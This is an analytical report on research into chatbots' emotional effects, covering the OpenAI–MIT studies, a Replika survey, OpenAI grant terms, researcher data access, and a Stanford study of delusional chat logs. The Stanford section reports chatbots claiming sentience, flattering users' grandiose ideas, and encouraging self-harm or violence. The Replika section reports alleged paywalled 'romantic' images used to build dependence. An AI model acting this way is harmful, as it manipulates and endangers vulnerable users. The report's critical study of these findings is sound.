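Company research also matters to regulators, who can demand internal results that a company would be unlikely to announce. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, demanded information from firms that offer AI companions. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* gave each firm 45 days to explain, among other things, how it makes money from users' engagement, how it enforces age limits, and what it measures and tests.

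Both sides in a lawsuit could use the OpenAI–MIT studies. People suing a chatbot company often need to show what it knew about a danger and when, and the studies make it hard for OpenAI to deny that it knew by March 2025 of a link between heavy use and emotional dependence. The company's lawyers could respond by citing the researchers' statements that the link is a correlation, that the work was preliminary and that many people use ChatGPT without trouble. Either a careful scientist or a careful lawyer would include those caveats, so their presence is little evidence of the company's motives.

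The studies are less useful in the court cases that have attracted the most attention. In one, a Florida mother sued Character.AI, a maker of companion chatbots, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. OpenAI and MIT excluded anyone who reported being under 18 and studied a general assistant, not a companion app. An average difference of a fraction of a point on a questionnaire also cannot show what caused one person's death. Expert witnesses would need that person's own conversations with the chatbot.

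Companies have a legal reason not to study emotional harm or publish what they find, because the results give their opponents evidence. Courts and regulators can weaken this incentive by asking what a company should have tested as well as what it found.

### Replika and the study of student users

One study of Replika, a companion app from the company Luka, had much more positive findings. Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024), in *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, surveyed 1,006 students who had used the app for more than a month. Thirty (3%) reported, unprompted, that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. The researchers, all from Stanford University, called this surprising and wanted further study before anyone drew conclusions.

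The researchers collected the data in late 2021. They emailed people chosen at random from a list of app users and gave a $20 gift card to each person who completed the survey. It took 40 to 60 minutes and included questionnaires on loneliness and social support, along with 13 open questions about participants' lives and experience of Replika. The researchers sorted the written answers into themes and checked that different readers usually assigned the same themes.

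This design can record what users believe about Replika but can't show how the app affected them. The researchers measured loneliness only once, so despite the paper's title they couldn't tell whether it had gone up or down. Ninety percent of participants were lonely, but lonely people may be more likely to download a companion app. The study also had no comparison group of similar students who didn't use Replika. Without the app, some of the thirty might have turned to a friend or a helpline, although their accounts deserve to be taken seriously.

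Surveying only people who have used the app for at least a month also favours the app. Suppose that it makes 100 of every 1,000 new users feel worse. If 80 of them stop using it within a month, and so do 600 of the other 900, the survey can reach only 320 people, including 20 who feel worse. The measured rate of harm would be about 6% instead of 10%, even if nobody had done anything improper. The survey would also miss anyone who had died because the app failed them.

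Maples and colleagues grouped the effects of Replika into four "outcomes", all of them benefits, from companionship to suicide prevention. About 63% of participants reported at least one. The researchers discuss complaints separately and briefly. One person felt dependent on the app, two were uncomfortable with its sexual conversations, and five saw the paid upgrades as a possible barrier to support. About 8% of participants, roughly 80 students, said that Replika had displaced their contact with other people, although nearly three times as many said that it had stimulated such contact. The displacement figure got little attention, but more than twice as many students reported displacement as credited the app with preventing a suicide attempt.

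The original paper had no funding acknowledgement. *Author Correction* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024) added one three weeks later, thanking Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence for a seed grant. Maples and colleagues don't say where they got the email list they used for recruitment, but it most likely came from Luka, since few others would have had one. They offer the data to other researchers on reasonable request.

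#### How the 3% figure travelled

Luka's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, promoted the app by talking about the study on podcasts, emphasising suicide in particular, according to 404 Media. In January 2024 she announced a mental health coach called Tomo, which 404 Media linked to the study. The same article describes screenshots on Reddit in which Replika encouraged suicide or failed to recognise what a user meant. These anecdotes can't establish how often this happens, but the thirty accounts in the study were volunteered in much the same way.

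Others overstated the finding. *AI Friends, Real Relationships with Eugenia Kuyda, Replika's Founder & CEO*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, described the research as "published in Nature", but it had appeared in a different journal, npj Mental Health Research. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review of the evidence, gives the result as 3% of "Replika users", although the participants were all students who had kept the app for over a month. Applied to the app's 25 million users at the time, 3% would mean 750,000 averted suicide attempts, which nothing in the survey supports. Euronews (2024) was more careful and reported some of the complaints alongside the thirty accounts.

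#### The complaint to the FTC

In January 2025, three campaign groups asked the FTC to investigate Luka. According to Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP, Young People’s Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint* (2025), the groups allege that Replika's advertisements promise therapeutic benefits without clinical proof, often misstate scientific research and use testimonials from people who don't exist. They also accuse the company of designing the app to create emotional dependence. Encode, one of the three, says the legal basis is the federal ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices.

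In the TIME article *AI Companion App Replika Faces FTC Complaint*, Chow (2025) reports one alleged tactic in which the chatbot sends a blurred "romantic" picture that the user must pay to see. Neither Chow nor the groups' announcement names the studies that Luka allegedly misrepresented, so Maples and colleagues' survey may not be among them. If it is, the fault would lie with the advertisements, since the researchers had warned against strong conclusions.

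Replika did not respond to TIME's requests for comment. Kuyda stepped down as chief executive in early 2025 but remains an adviser. In MindSite News' *AI Can’t Replace a Therapist, But Millions Use It Like One* (2026), she responded to the worry that people might isolate themselves with AI friends by saying that she talks openly about such risks. Her answer doesn't address the charge about advertising. A complaint to the FTC is only a request for an investigation, and the claims in this one are allegations from groups that campaign against companion apps. One of the groups was already involved in a lawsuit against Character.AI. Chow thought it unclear whether the agency would investigate under a new chairman who favoured lighter regulation.

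### Four tests for evidence and cover

Luka apparently did not fund a study that benefited it greatly, while OpenAI helped run one that brought it bad headlines. The source of funding is therefore a poor guide to whether research works as evidence or as reputational cover, and four other questions are more useful.

| Test | OpenAI–MIT studies | Replika survey |
|---|---|---|
| Could the result have embarrassed the company? | Yes, and it did, although the trial had no group without ChatGPT | Only partly, because people who left within a month could not take part |
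| Can outsiders check it? | Partly: the trial's tables and the classifiers' questions are public, but the chat logs are not | Partly: the data are available on request, but the people who left can't be traced |
| Did the product change because of it? | Slowly, if at all: the break reminder waited for reports of harm | Luka announced a new product after the study, which is not the same as making the app safer |
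| Are public claims no stronger than the data? | Mostly in the announcement, but not in Altman's statement of October 2025 | No, if the complaint is right about the advertisements |

The OpenAI–MIT studies do fairly well on the questions about embarrassment and checking, which concern the research itself. They deserve to be read as evidence, within the limits of their design. OpenAI does worse on the questions about its own conduct. In 2025 it asked the public to trust that it had dealt with a problem, without publishing the figures that would show it. The survey of Replika users is weaker as research, though the paper acknowledges much of that weakness. The survey's use in promotion comes closer to reputational cover, because Kuyda stressed its most dramatic finding even though the design could not establish what caused it.

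The influence of research on product changes is the hardest to judge fairly. Companies often change their chatbots, and a study, a lawsuit, a newspaper story or a competitor may prompt them to do so. Reports of harm made it urgent for OpenAI to finally act on the idea of break reminders, but the March research may have meant that a proposal was ready. An outsider who saw only the finished feature could not tell how much each had contributed. If employees had not spoken to the New York Times, the public might have credited the study with a prompt change or assumed that it had no influence.

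It would also be unfair to demand a change after every study. Fang and colleagues found no significant effect of voice, so their trial gave OpenAI no reason to redesign its voices. The launch of Tomo suggests that a company can also respond to research with a change that is easy to trace but does nothing for safety.

A developer could make the test much more useful by committing to a response before the results are in. For example, it could announce that if dependence rises among the heaviest tenth of users, it will try break reminders within three months and publish what happens. Outsiders could then judge it by whether it kept the promise, without having to guess at its motives or wait for leaked meeting minutes.

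## What outside researchers can get: company grants, chat data and legal access

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI offered $5 million for outside research on how generative AI affects people aged 13 to 17, especially their social and emotional development. A single project can receive up to $1 million, ten times the limit for the company's earlier mental health grants. But the published terms, in OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026), don't include access to ChatGPT's records, which researchers can't buy elsewhere.

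### The grants for research on teenagers

OpenAI accepts almost any research method and invites proposals on subjects such as friendship, self-esteem, time spent with AI and the value of safeguards. Applicants had four weeks to submit a proposal of up to three pages, and the company promised decisions by 13 November. A panel of its own experts and advisers judges the proposals against ten criteria. One is "independence and credibility", the ability to produce trustworthy findings whether or not they suit AI companies.

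OpenAI therefore judges the independence of the researchers it will pay. SmarterArticles' *The Experiment Already Running* (2026), a critical essay on a personal website, points out that the company names no outside chair for the panel and doesn't say how much each criterion counts. Two of the other criteria favour work useful to OpenAI. Projects score better if their results can guide decisions on products, safeguards or regulation, and if they complement the company's internal research.

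The programme's terms don't rule out asking whether a chatbot can be safe for a 15-year-old at all, though the essay's author suspects that a programme built around how teenagers use AI will avoid that question. The priorities include time spent with AI and its relationship to human connection, so a team could propose a trial in which some teenagers stop using ChatGPT. The proposals OpenAI funds will be better evidence of what it wants to know than the wording of the criteria.

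OpenAI also prefers projects that involve ChatGPT. Critics would have more reason to complain if the company paid only for studies of its competitors, though the preference may look self-serving.

OpenAI strongly encourages researchers to make their findings public but doesn't require it. They must give the company a final report on every project, plus an interim update in the first quarter of 2027 with early findings where appropriate. A result could therefore reach OpenAI and nobody else. The researchers would usually decide whether to publish, and most academics want to, but some may hesitate to release a result that embarrasses OpenAI if they hope for another grant.

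The published terms don't give OpenAI a right to review or approve papers, but winners may also have to sign a grant agreement, where such a right would normally appear. OpenAI could remove the doubt by publishing a standard agreement that lets researchers publish without its permission.

The interim update lets OpenAI fix any failing safeguard before the paper comes out, but it also gives the company time to prepare a response. The deadline may also affect which methods researchers choose. As SmarterArticles notes, a team that hears in mid-November has about four months before the update is due, and must first get ethics approval for research on minors. Longer studies can still go ahead, but they will have little to report by then.

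### How far the money goes

OpenAI's mental health programme, announced in December 2025, was much smaller. It offered up to $2 million in total, in grants of $5,000 to $100,000 (OpenAI, 2025). If every winner received the maximum, the money would cover 20 projects. More than 1,000 teams or individuals applied, according to OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025). In a January 2026 update, the company said it had notified the winners but didn't name them.

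In *Beware of OpenAI's 'Grantwashing' on AI Harms*, Matias and Epps (2025) called the programme grantwashing. They use the term for when a company under scrutiny gives a small sum to research that can't succeed because the company withholds the necessary money and data. Matias, at Cornell University, and Epps, at the University of California, Riverside, both study technology and its effects on people.

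OpenAI's mental health grants go up to $100,000, while the median research project grant from the US National Institute of Mental Health was $642,918 in 2024. Payments to the 981 participants in the OpenAI–MIT trial came to about $98,000, so OpenAI's largest grant would have left about $2,000 for everything else. A trial comparing two groups would need roughly 1,600 people in each to have a good chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation. Paying each participant $100 would cost $320,000.

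For a few tens of thousands of dollars, a team can interview bereaved people about chatbots or test whether ChatGPT recognises slang for self-harm, so Matias and Epps go too far when they say that underfunded studies "inevitably" produce inconclusive results. OpenAI suggested both kinds of project, but none of its nine suggested topics was whether chatbots make people lonelier or emotionally dependent. Applicants could propose other subjects, but they would have struggled to answer that question with the money available.

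The criticism of grant size applies less to the programme on teenagers. An award of $1 million is about one and a half times the median that Matias and Epps cite, although they don't say whether their figure covers one year or a whole project. The award could pay for a trial as large as the OpenAI–MIT one, including staff and a group that goes without ChatGPT. Their criticism about data still applies in full.

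They also argue that researchers who take company money can lose the trust of the people they need to study. They report that in their own projects, grieving families who blamed a technology company for a death refused to talk to scientists the company had funded. Lawyers can also use the funding to challenge a scientist who testifies in court. Researchers face these problems even if the sponsor never interferes.

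In 2019 Meta announced grants of $50,000 each to six scientists studying safety and well-being on Instagram. According to a court ruling that Matias and Epps quote, Meta's leaders were meanwhile pressing internal researchers to "amend their research to limit Meta's potential liability". Nothing comparable has come out about OpenAI's work on emotional use. Meta's case shows that a company can support outside research while interfering with its own, so readers can infer little from a grant programme about how the company treats its internal findings.

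As an alternative, Matias and Epps want AI companies to give 3–5% of their annual research budgets to independent safety science. The idea comes from the Human Genome Project, which set aside that share for research on ethical, legal and social questions. $5 million is 3% of a roughly $167 million research budget, and a company that trains the largest AI models spends far more than that.

#### Grants that OpenAI does not hand out itself

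OpenAI has sometimes funded programmes run by others. It contributed $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a fund that the UK government's AI Security Institute set up for research on keeping advanced AI under control. According to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, the institute selects projects through its existing process, and OpenAI says its contribution doesn't influence the choice. The fund doesn't cover loneliness or emotional dependence, but the same arrangement would work for research on them.

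A more relevant pledge came in November 2026, when OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children’s safety* committed $2 million to a research network under an international coalition for children's rights. Under the accompanying charter, research teams control their conclusions, and findings will be published even if negative or inconclusive. These promises are stronger than those in the September programme. But the money is for developing measurement tools, so it may be years before researchers use them to find out whether chatbots affect children's friendships.

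Other recent support for academics has little to do with the emotional effects of chatbots. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) reports that the offer is aimed at mathematics and the sciences, and that it does not include the model's internal parameters or training data, which people who study AI itself have asked for. OpenAI and Anthropic say that restricting the parameters helps prevent misuse. The offer is part of a commitment of more than $250 million to outside science through 2027. The $5 million for research on teenagers is equivalent to 2% of that sum.

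Meta (2026) announced $2 million for five US universities to use its models in medicine and science. In one project, a researcher at Indiana University is studying how chatbots and social robots could adapt to people with dementia. The project concerns how to make chatbots better companions, and the announcement includes no study of whether Meta's own chatbots make users lonelier.

### Usage data under OpenAI's review

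Through its Economic Research Exchange, launched in June, OpenAI gives selected outside researchers who study the economy approved data on how people use its products (OpenAI, 2026). The researchers must sign a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI says it will not share conversations under any circumstances.

The researchers control the design and analysis but must coordinate publication through "the agreed OpenAI review path". OpenAI says this is to ensure accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context". Accuracy, privacy and legal compliance are reasonable grounds for a check before publication, but "appropriate context" is vaguer and could cover anything from correcting a misleading comparison to asking for a more flattering introduction.

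The published terms of OpenAI's programmes therefore differ in what they offer and what they require in return.

| Programme | Money | Publication | Data from OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health, December 2025 | $5,000 to $100,000 per project | Papers among the suggested results | None offered |
| Economics, June 2026 | $25,000, plus $7,500 a month for an assistant | Through OpenAI's review | Usage data, but no conversations |
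| Teenagers, September 2026 | Up to $1 million per project | Encouraged but not required | None offered |
| Children's safety network, November 2026 | $2 million in total | Promised, including negative results | None offered |

No programme in the table gives researchers both usage data and freedom from company review. But the economics programme shows that OpenAI can check outside researchers, prepare data for them and supervise their access. The company could do the same for research on emotional use. Even without the text of chats, researchers could use records of when and for how long people use ChatGPT to find out whether very long sessions happen mostly at night, or whether break reminders shorten them.

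A limited review would protect users without giving the company much influence. OpenAI could have 30 days to identify personal information or factual errors, and the researchers could then publish despite any other objection. Readers could also judge the review better if papers listed the company's requested changes in an appendix.

### The Stanford study of delusional conversations

Researchers who want chat logs usually have to ask users for them. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), Moore, Anthis and colleagues, many of them at Stanford University, collected the chat histories of 19 people who had suffered psychological harm that they or their families linked to a chatbot. The histories contain 391,562 messages from 4,761 conversations.

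#### Finding and labelling the logs

From September 2025 to January 2026, the team invited people to upload their chat logs through an online survey. It advertised through public announcements, a private social media site and word of mouth. Other logs came from the Human Line Project, a support group for people who say AI has harmed them, which passed them on with personal details removed. Journalists also referred some participants after investigating their stories.

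The researchers left out logs in languages other than English, files they couldn't easily process and logs without signs of delusion. The last exclusion makes sense in a study of what happens during delusional conversations, but it means the results can't show how often such conversations occur.

The team read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes for what users and chatbots did, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts or a chatbot claiming to be sentient. It then had one of Google's Gemini models score every message from 0 to 10 for each relevant code, with the three preceding messages as context. For most codes, a score of 7 or more counted as a match.

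To test the labels, team members judged 560 messages without seeing the model's answers. The model's labels matched the human majority 77.9% of the time and scored 0.57 on Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. The human raters scored 0.61 among themselves on a similar measure, so the model did almost as well as another person would have.

That average includes some poor results. For messages in which a chatbot misrepresents its abilities, agreement between the model and the humans was only 0.08, barely better than chance. Two researchers also read every message the model had flagged for violent or suicidal thoughts. They accepted only 82 of the 133 flagged for violent thoughts, and 69 of the 81 flagged for suicidal thoughts. The team used these corrected counts, but nobody individually checked the hundreds of thousands of other messages.

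#### What was in the conversations

About 15.5% of users' messages showed delusional thinking. The chatbots implied or claimed that they were sentient in 21.2% of their messages, and attributed grand significance to users or their ideas in 37.5%. After a romantic message, conversations tended to go on more than twice as long as others. The researchers treat this as a correlation, since romance may keep people talking or may arise among people who are already absorbed.

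The replies to people in crisis are more worrying. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases but encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. One participant died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

The paper gives inconsistent figures for two findings. Moore and colleagues write in one place that all 19 users expressed romantic interest in the chatbot, and in another that 15 did. They also write that chatbots encouraged violence after a third of violent messages, but elsewhere they put this at 17%. The 17% may be a mix-up, because in their chart 16.7% is the rate at which chatbots discouraged violence. Unlike the OpenAI–MIT reports at their release, this paper had been peer reviewed, but the reviewers evidently missed these inconsistencies.

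A more basic limitation is that the study has no logs from heavy users who came to no harm for comparison. If chatbots flattered those users just as often, flattery alone couldn't explain the delusions, though it might still be dangerous for vulnerable people. Moore and colleagues describe their codes as a way to characterise these conversations. They don't claim to have found causes, and they warn against using the codes to diagnose anyone.

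#### OpenAI's money and its objection

OpenAI gave the team money, and both OpenAI and Google gave it access to tools in the form of credits for using their models. The credits save researchers money, but anyone can buy the same service, so they don't provide privileged access to users' data.

The work's other backers included the US National Science Foundation. Stanford HAI's *AI's Delusional Spirals and What to Do About Them* says the university's AI institute paid for part of it. Jared Moore, the first author, had a fellowship from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI. The study therefore had support from organisations with opposing interests. The Human Line Project, which supplied some of the logs, also has its own position.

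OpenAI objected to conclusions drawn from a few people chosen because they had reported harm, and said the results didn't reflect its newer models. According to Newsbeast, it also said it had supported the research because the subject was important, without endorsing the conclusions.

The objection to generalising is correct, and Moore and colleagues acknowledge that their sample isn't representative. The objection about newer models is weaker. About 81% of the conversations were with GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since withdrawn, but 11.8% were with its successor, GPT-5, and the researchers found flattery and delusional content in those too. They had too little data to say whether GPT-5 was better.

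OpenAI is also the only party that could show how typical these conversations are, by applying the team's published codes to a random sample of its own logs and reporting the result. It can fairly say that 19 cases don't represent hundreds of millions of users, but without those figures outsiders can't find out how unrepresentative the cases are.

Futurism's *Crunching Numbers* reports that the founder of the Human Line Project said the findings matched the 350 cases his group had received. This suggests that the 19 are not outliers among people who report harm. But some of the 19 came through the same group, so the match isn't independent confirmation, and it doesn't show how common the problem is among all users.

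The case offers one encouraging sign that funded researchers can remain independent. Moore and colleagues accepted funding from OpenAI and then recommended that general-purpose chatbots stop expressing romantic or platonic interest in users, which would require changes to a product many people enjoy. They also urged companies to share anonymised records of harmful and borderline cases with independent researchers, and to publish safety experiments whatever the outcome.

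One critical paper can't show that company money never affects what researchers write, because the record wouldn't reveal who softened their conclusions or abandoned a project. OpenAI's gift made the study cheaper but didn't improve the sample, because the team still depended on volunteers as much as any unfunded group would.

### What developers hold and what outsiders can use

A developer's records have four advantages for research on emotional use. They contain full conversation histories, so an analyst can see when someone first confided in the chatbot. Account identifiers link each person's conversations to one another and to facts such as age or subscription. The developer also knows which version of the model wrote each reply and which users were randomly assigned an experimental feature.

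The last two are easy to underestimate. Moore and colleagues couldn't determine which model nine of their 19 participants had used, so they couldn't fully compare older and newer versions. Experiments matter even more, because a company that tests a warmer personality on a million people has evidence about that personality's effects that donated logs can't provide.

Outsiders have to work with other sources, each with a bias.

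| Source | What it contains | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Donated logs | Histories that users agree to hand over | People with a serious problem, or with nothing to hide, may be more willing |
| Public chat datasets | Conversations from people who let researchers publish them | Users who expect publication may avoid private subjects |
| Shared links | Single conversations that users made public | People share what is funny, impressive or alarming |
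| Surveys | Answers about use and feelings | Faulty memory, embarrassment and the wording of questions |
| Test accounts | Conversations that researchers conduct themselves | A script can differ from what real users say |

The bias in donated logs can be very large. If one user in 1,000 had had a delusional episode, and these users were 200 times as likely as others to donate their logs, they would make up about one in six donors. The logs could still be an excellent record of how such episodes develop, but an estimate of how common the episodes are based on those logs would be more than 160 times too high.

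A general appeal for chat histories may instead attract people who mostly ask about recipes and computer code, while those who confide in a chatbot every night refuse. Paying donors may help recruit a broader group, but it won't persuade everyone, and people can delete embarrassing conversations before donating the rest.

Public datasets and shared chat links are easier to obtain because they're open to anyone, but they usually don't show what happened to the user afterwards. A researcher can count how often a chatbot responds to loneliness with affection, but can't tell whether the person felt better, came back the next day or cancelled plans with a friend. These sources are more useful for testing classifiers than for studying emotional dependence.

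Surveys can be representative, unlike most logs from volunteers, but their results depend heavily on the question asked. Moore and colleagues cite one survey in which 13% of US teenagers reported using generative AI for emotional support, and another in which 52% reported regularly using AI for companionship. Both may be accurate, since a teenager who jokes with a character on an app every day might call it companionship but not emotional support.

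Outside researchers can test a chatbot without anyone's data by registering their own accounts. The campaign group Common Sense Media registered accounts as teenagers and sent more than 4,000 prompts to test ChatGPT for Teens, a restricted version that OpenAI introduced in August 2026. According to TechRadar's *'Unacceptable risk': ChatGPT's new teen safety features fail to protect children*, the testers spent up to an hour discussing suicidal thoughts, self-harm and eating disorders through new accounts linked to parents, but no parent received an alert. The testers triggered alerts only with older accounts that had weeks of relevant conversations.

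That difference suggests a gap in protection that OpenAI had not advertised, and the testers found it without needing the company's permission. The main weakness of such tests is that a chatbot may respond differently to a new account than to one a teenager has used for a year. Researchers also need to study real users to learn how the conversations affect people.

Researchers can offset some of these biases by combining sources. For example, if survey respondents also donate their chat logs, a team can compare what they remember with what they did. It can also compare donors with respondents who refused, to learn something about who is missing from the logs. Combining sources costs more than using one, and researchers still won't learn what the developer found in its own experiments.

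### Legal routes to company records

In the European Union, researchers may have a legal right to company data. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms and search engines to give approved researchers access to data for studies of risks to society. According to Matias and Epps, European regulators were still deciding in December 2025 whether these requirements would apply to OpenAI. The pair wrote that the company could open its data voluntarily in the meantime.

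A legal right of access to company data would change researchers' relationship with the company more than a larger grant would. The company could no longer turn down a question because it didn't fit its research priorities, and researchers who published an unwelcome result wouldn't risk their next grant. The right wouldn't guarantee access to conversations, though, because regulators would still have to decide which records a study needed and how to protect the people in them.

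The United States has relied more on regulators to collect information themselves. In 2025, the Federal Trade Commission sent orders to seven companies, which SmarterArticles lists as Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It demanded, among other things, statistics on sensitive conversations with minors and details, by age group, of the measures each company had tested or introduced.

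The orders cover several companies, so their answers can be compared. But the answers go to the agency, and researchers will see only what it publishes. Published totals would be less useful than the underlying data, because outsiders couldn't check how each company had counted "sensitive" conversations.

California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, regulates companion chatbots more directly. According to SmarterArticles, the law requires companies to tell users that the chatbot isn't human, document how they respond to suicidal content, refer people in crisis to help, and detect and protect minors. Outsiders can check some of this by using the chatbot, but they would need records of actual conversations to learn how often the documented procedures work.

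Lawsuits can force a company to disclose documents it has kept private, as in the ruling about Meta's pressure on its researchers. But lawsuits are a haphazard source of research data, because lawyers look for evidence about one person's case and courts can keep documents confidential. A scientist studying loneliness would also need records from many users who never sued.

Digital Watch's *G7 agrees on the first common principles on protecting children online* reports that G7 digital ministers also called for better access to data on how digital services affect children's well-being, in principles that mention AI chatbots. Researchers cannot enforce this call, but it may encourage governments to pass laws that researchers can use, and it makes it harder for companies to present data access as an unusual demand.

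### Privacy and ways to protect it

The main objection to wider access is that people tell chatbots things they would tell nobody else. A conversation about a marriage also contains private details about the user's spouse, who never agreed to share them. Removing names doesn't solve this, since a job, a town and an unusual illness may be enough to identify someone. Moore and colleagues removed personal details from their logs and still chose not to release them in full.

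The privacy objection to sharing chats may be convenient for a company, but it can still be right. If researchers leaked the conversations of suicidal teenagers, they could do serious harm and deter others from seeking help. Some kinds of access may still carry an acceptable risk, because outsiders can learn a good deal without taking copies of anyone's messages.

The simplest solution is to ask users for consent. OpenAI could add a button that lets them donate their chat history, labeled with the model versions used, to an independent archive. Donors would still differ from other users, and they can't consent on behalf of the people they write about. But researchers would get complete histories, and OpenAI could help correct for selection bias by publishing how donors compare with other users in age and amount of use.

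A secure room lets approved researchers study more sensitive data but not copy it. They work on site or over a controlled connection, and a reviewer checks that their results don't identify anyone before they can take the results away. Official statisticians have long allowed research on tax and health records this way. But researchers can still read what people wrote, so a secure room suits small samples with strong safeguards better than everyone's conversations.

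In the third approach, researchers send their code to the company, which runs it and returns only totals. OpenAI's own study of its chat logs showed that the main step is possible by reducing conversations to labels without anyone reading them. If that protected privacy well enough for OpenAI's own research, the company can't refuse outside researchers' questions on privacy grounds alone.

Even totals can reveal something about individuals. Suppose a researcher asks how many people in a group of 1,000 show signs of suicidal planning, and the answer is 14. If the answer is 13 after one person leaves the group, the researcher knows that person showed those signs. The usual protection is to add a small random error to each total. An error of around ten would hide any individual but hardly affect a count of 1,500. The company also has to limit how often researchers can repeat a question, because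 otherwise they could average out the errors.

Outsiders would still have to trust the company to run their code on the right data. It might leave out a group of users by mistake, or because of an exclusion rule that nobody thought to mention. Volunteers could provide a partial check by donating their logs to the researchers. If 500 people did so, the company could run the same code on their accounts, and the two sets of results should match. If the researchers found 2,000 emotional conversations and the company found only 1,800, the difference would need to be explained.

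A weakness of this check is that the company would know which accounts the researchers could see and might handle them more carefully than the rest. An independent auditor allowed to inspect the whole process could fix this. The auditor would need to verify only which conversations were analyzed and whether the code ran unchanged, and could do most of that without reading the conversations.

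## What studies without developer control have found

Outside researchers can't inspect a company's chat logs, but several groups have asked people to start or stop using a chatbot and recorded what happened. Some of these studies had comparison groups that the OpenAI–MIT trial lacked. They found that people often feel better straight after talking to a friendly chatbot. But none of the five longer randomised trials found that using one made people less lonely in the long run, and two suggest that it makes them slightly lonelier.

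### Two weeks without AI assistants

OpenAI helped pay the participants in the deactivation experiment by Zhao and colleagues, although the paper's title page lists only universities. The money came through the mental health grant programme that Matias and Epps had criticised. The researchers say they chose to study ChatGPT before they received the grant, and that OpenAI had no role in the design, the analysis or the decision to publish. Lujain Ibrahim, a co-author, now works at Google DeepMind, and the first author held internships at Microsoft and Apple in 2026. Stanford's AI institute and the US National Science Foundation also funded the study.

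Based on the published rates, participants received at most about $40,000 in total, well within the programme's limit for a single project. The study found that people were less lonely without OpenAI's product, a result that a sponsor would be unlikely to welcome. Matias and Epps had predicted that studies on such budgets would be inconclusive.

The researchers recruited 625 people in the United States who said they used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, about three times the average in the OpenAI–MIT trial. They randomly assigned 306 of them to give up all AI assistants for 14 days and the other 319 to do so for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from any device. Participants answered surveys before, during and after the two weeks, and the researchers compared how much the groups had changed:

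*effect = change in the 14-day group − change in the one-day group*

Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group (p = 0.03). The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.19, so the true effect could be trivial or almost twice the estimate. On the loneliness scale in the OpenAI–MIT trial, 0.10 standard deviations would equal a change of a little over half a step on one of its eight questions.

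The 14-day group also saw people in person more often (by 0.18 standard deviations) and reported more social support (by 0.10). Mood and general well-being did not change detectably. Time spent socialising did not differ significantly between the groups on average (p = 0.08), although Zhao and colleagues write in their abstract that it increased significantly. The gap between the groups did widen significantly from day to day.

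Very little of this concerns affective use. About 84% of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and relationships and personal reflection made up 3.2% of their conversation topics. The researchers suggest that people ask a chatbot for help they would otherwise have sought from a colleague or relative, and so lose some everyday contact. In 7.7% of the written answers, participants described turning to people instead of AI, for example to ask for recipes. But in 42% of the answers, participants reported little or no change in their social life, so the explanation probably applies to a minority.

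#### The missing comparison

People in the one-day group could soon return to their usual habits, so the difference between the groups estimates the effect of ordinary use compared with no use. The OpenAI–MIT trial could not estimate that effect.

Taking a tool away from people who rely on it isn't quite the reverse of introducing it, because someone who has used ChatGPT for two years may have lost the habit of asking colleagues for help. Loneliness fell more among people who had held their accounts longer, which fits this idea.

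After people stopped using ChatGPT, loneliness did not fall more among those who had used it longer each day. If longer use caused loneliness, as many readers took the OpenAI–MIT correlation to mean, it should have fallen most among the heaviest users. Participants estimated their own daily use, and the result is too imprecise to rule out a modest difference. Still, it gives some support to the view that lonelier people choose to talk to ChatGPT for longer.

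#### What self-reports leave uncertain

Participants knew which group they were in and rated their own loneliness. Someone who has gone without AI for two weeks may be proud of it, expect to benefit or guess what the researchers hope to find. Zhao and colleagues gave the control group a one-day break partly to reduce this problem, but one day without AI is much less of an achievement than two weeks. Mood ratings did not change, which is mildly reassuring, because a general wish to report improvement or pleasure at earning an $80 bonus would probably have raised them too.

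Two weeks after the experiment, the 14-day group was still less lonely than the control group, by 0.16 standard deviations (p = 0.02). Its members also reported using AI much less. But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, usage didn't differ significantly between the two groups. Usage varied so much from person to person that a real difference may have gone undetected. If there was no real difference, people overstated how much they had cut back, and may have overstated their recovery from loneliness too.

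About 86% of the 14-day group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the control group, who could earn a bonus of only $5.71. This difference in dropout is unlikely to explain the result on its own. By a rough calculation, the extra people missing from the control group would need to have improved by about 0.7 standard deviations more than those who stayed.

The researchers also changed their main analysis after registering it, from a comparison of the first and last surveys to a model that uses all the surveys. They report that an analysis closer to the original plan gave estimates of similar size and direction. A more lasting limitation is that people unwilling to give up AI for $40 a week, perhaps because they depend on a chatbot, could not take part.

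### Adding a daily conversation

A French experiment, reported by Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, tested the opposite change by asking some participants to have at least one personal conversation a day for 28 days with any AI tool they liked, while the others carried on as usual. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, says the study included 12,365 people.

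Compared with the control group, people assigned to talk to AI became lonelier, more depressed and less satisfied with life. Although they enjoyed the conversations, they ate dinner alone more often and spent less time in person with friends and family.

The three economists work at the Paris School of Economics and CEPREMAP, a research centre. *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026), the entry they registered before the trial began, lists no sponsor. They never saw the conversations, and participants kept their own count of the days they took part, so nobody can check how closely participants followed the instructions. The planned sample was large enough to detect a difference of 0.06 standard deviations, so the trial can produce a statistically significant result even when the change is too small for most people to notice.

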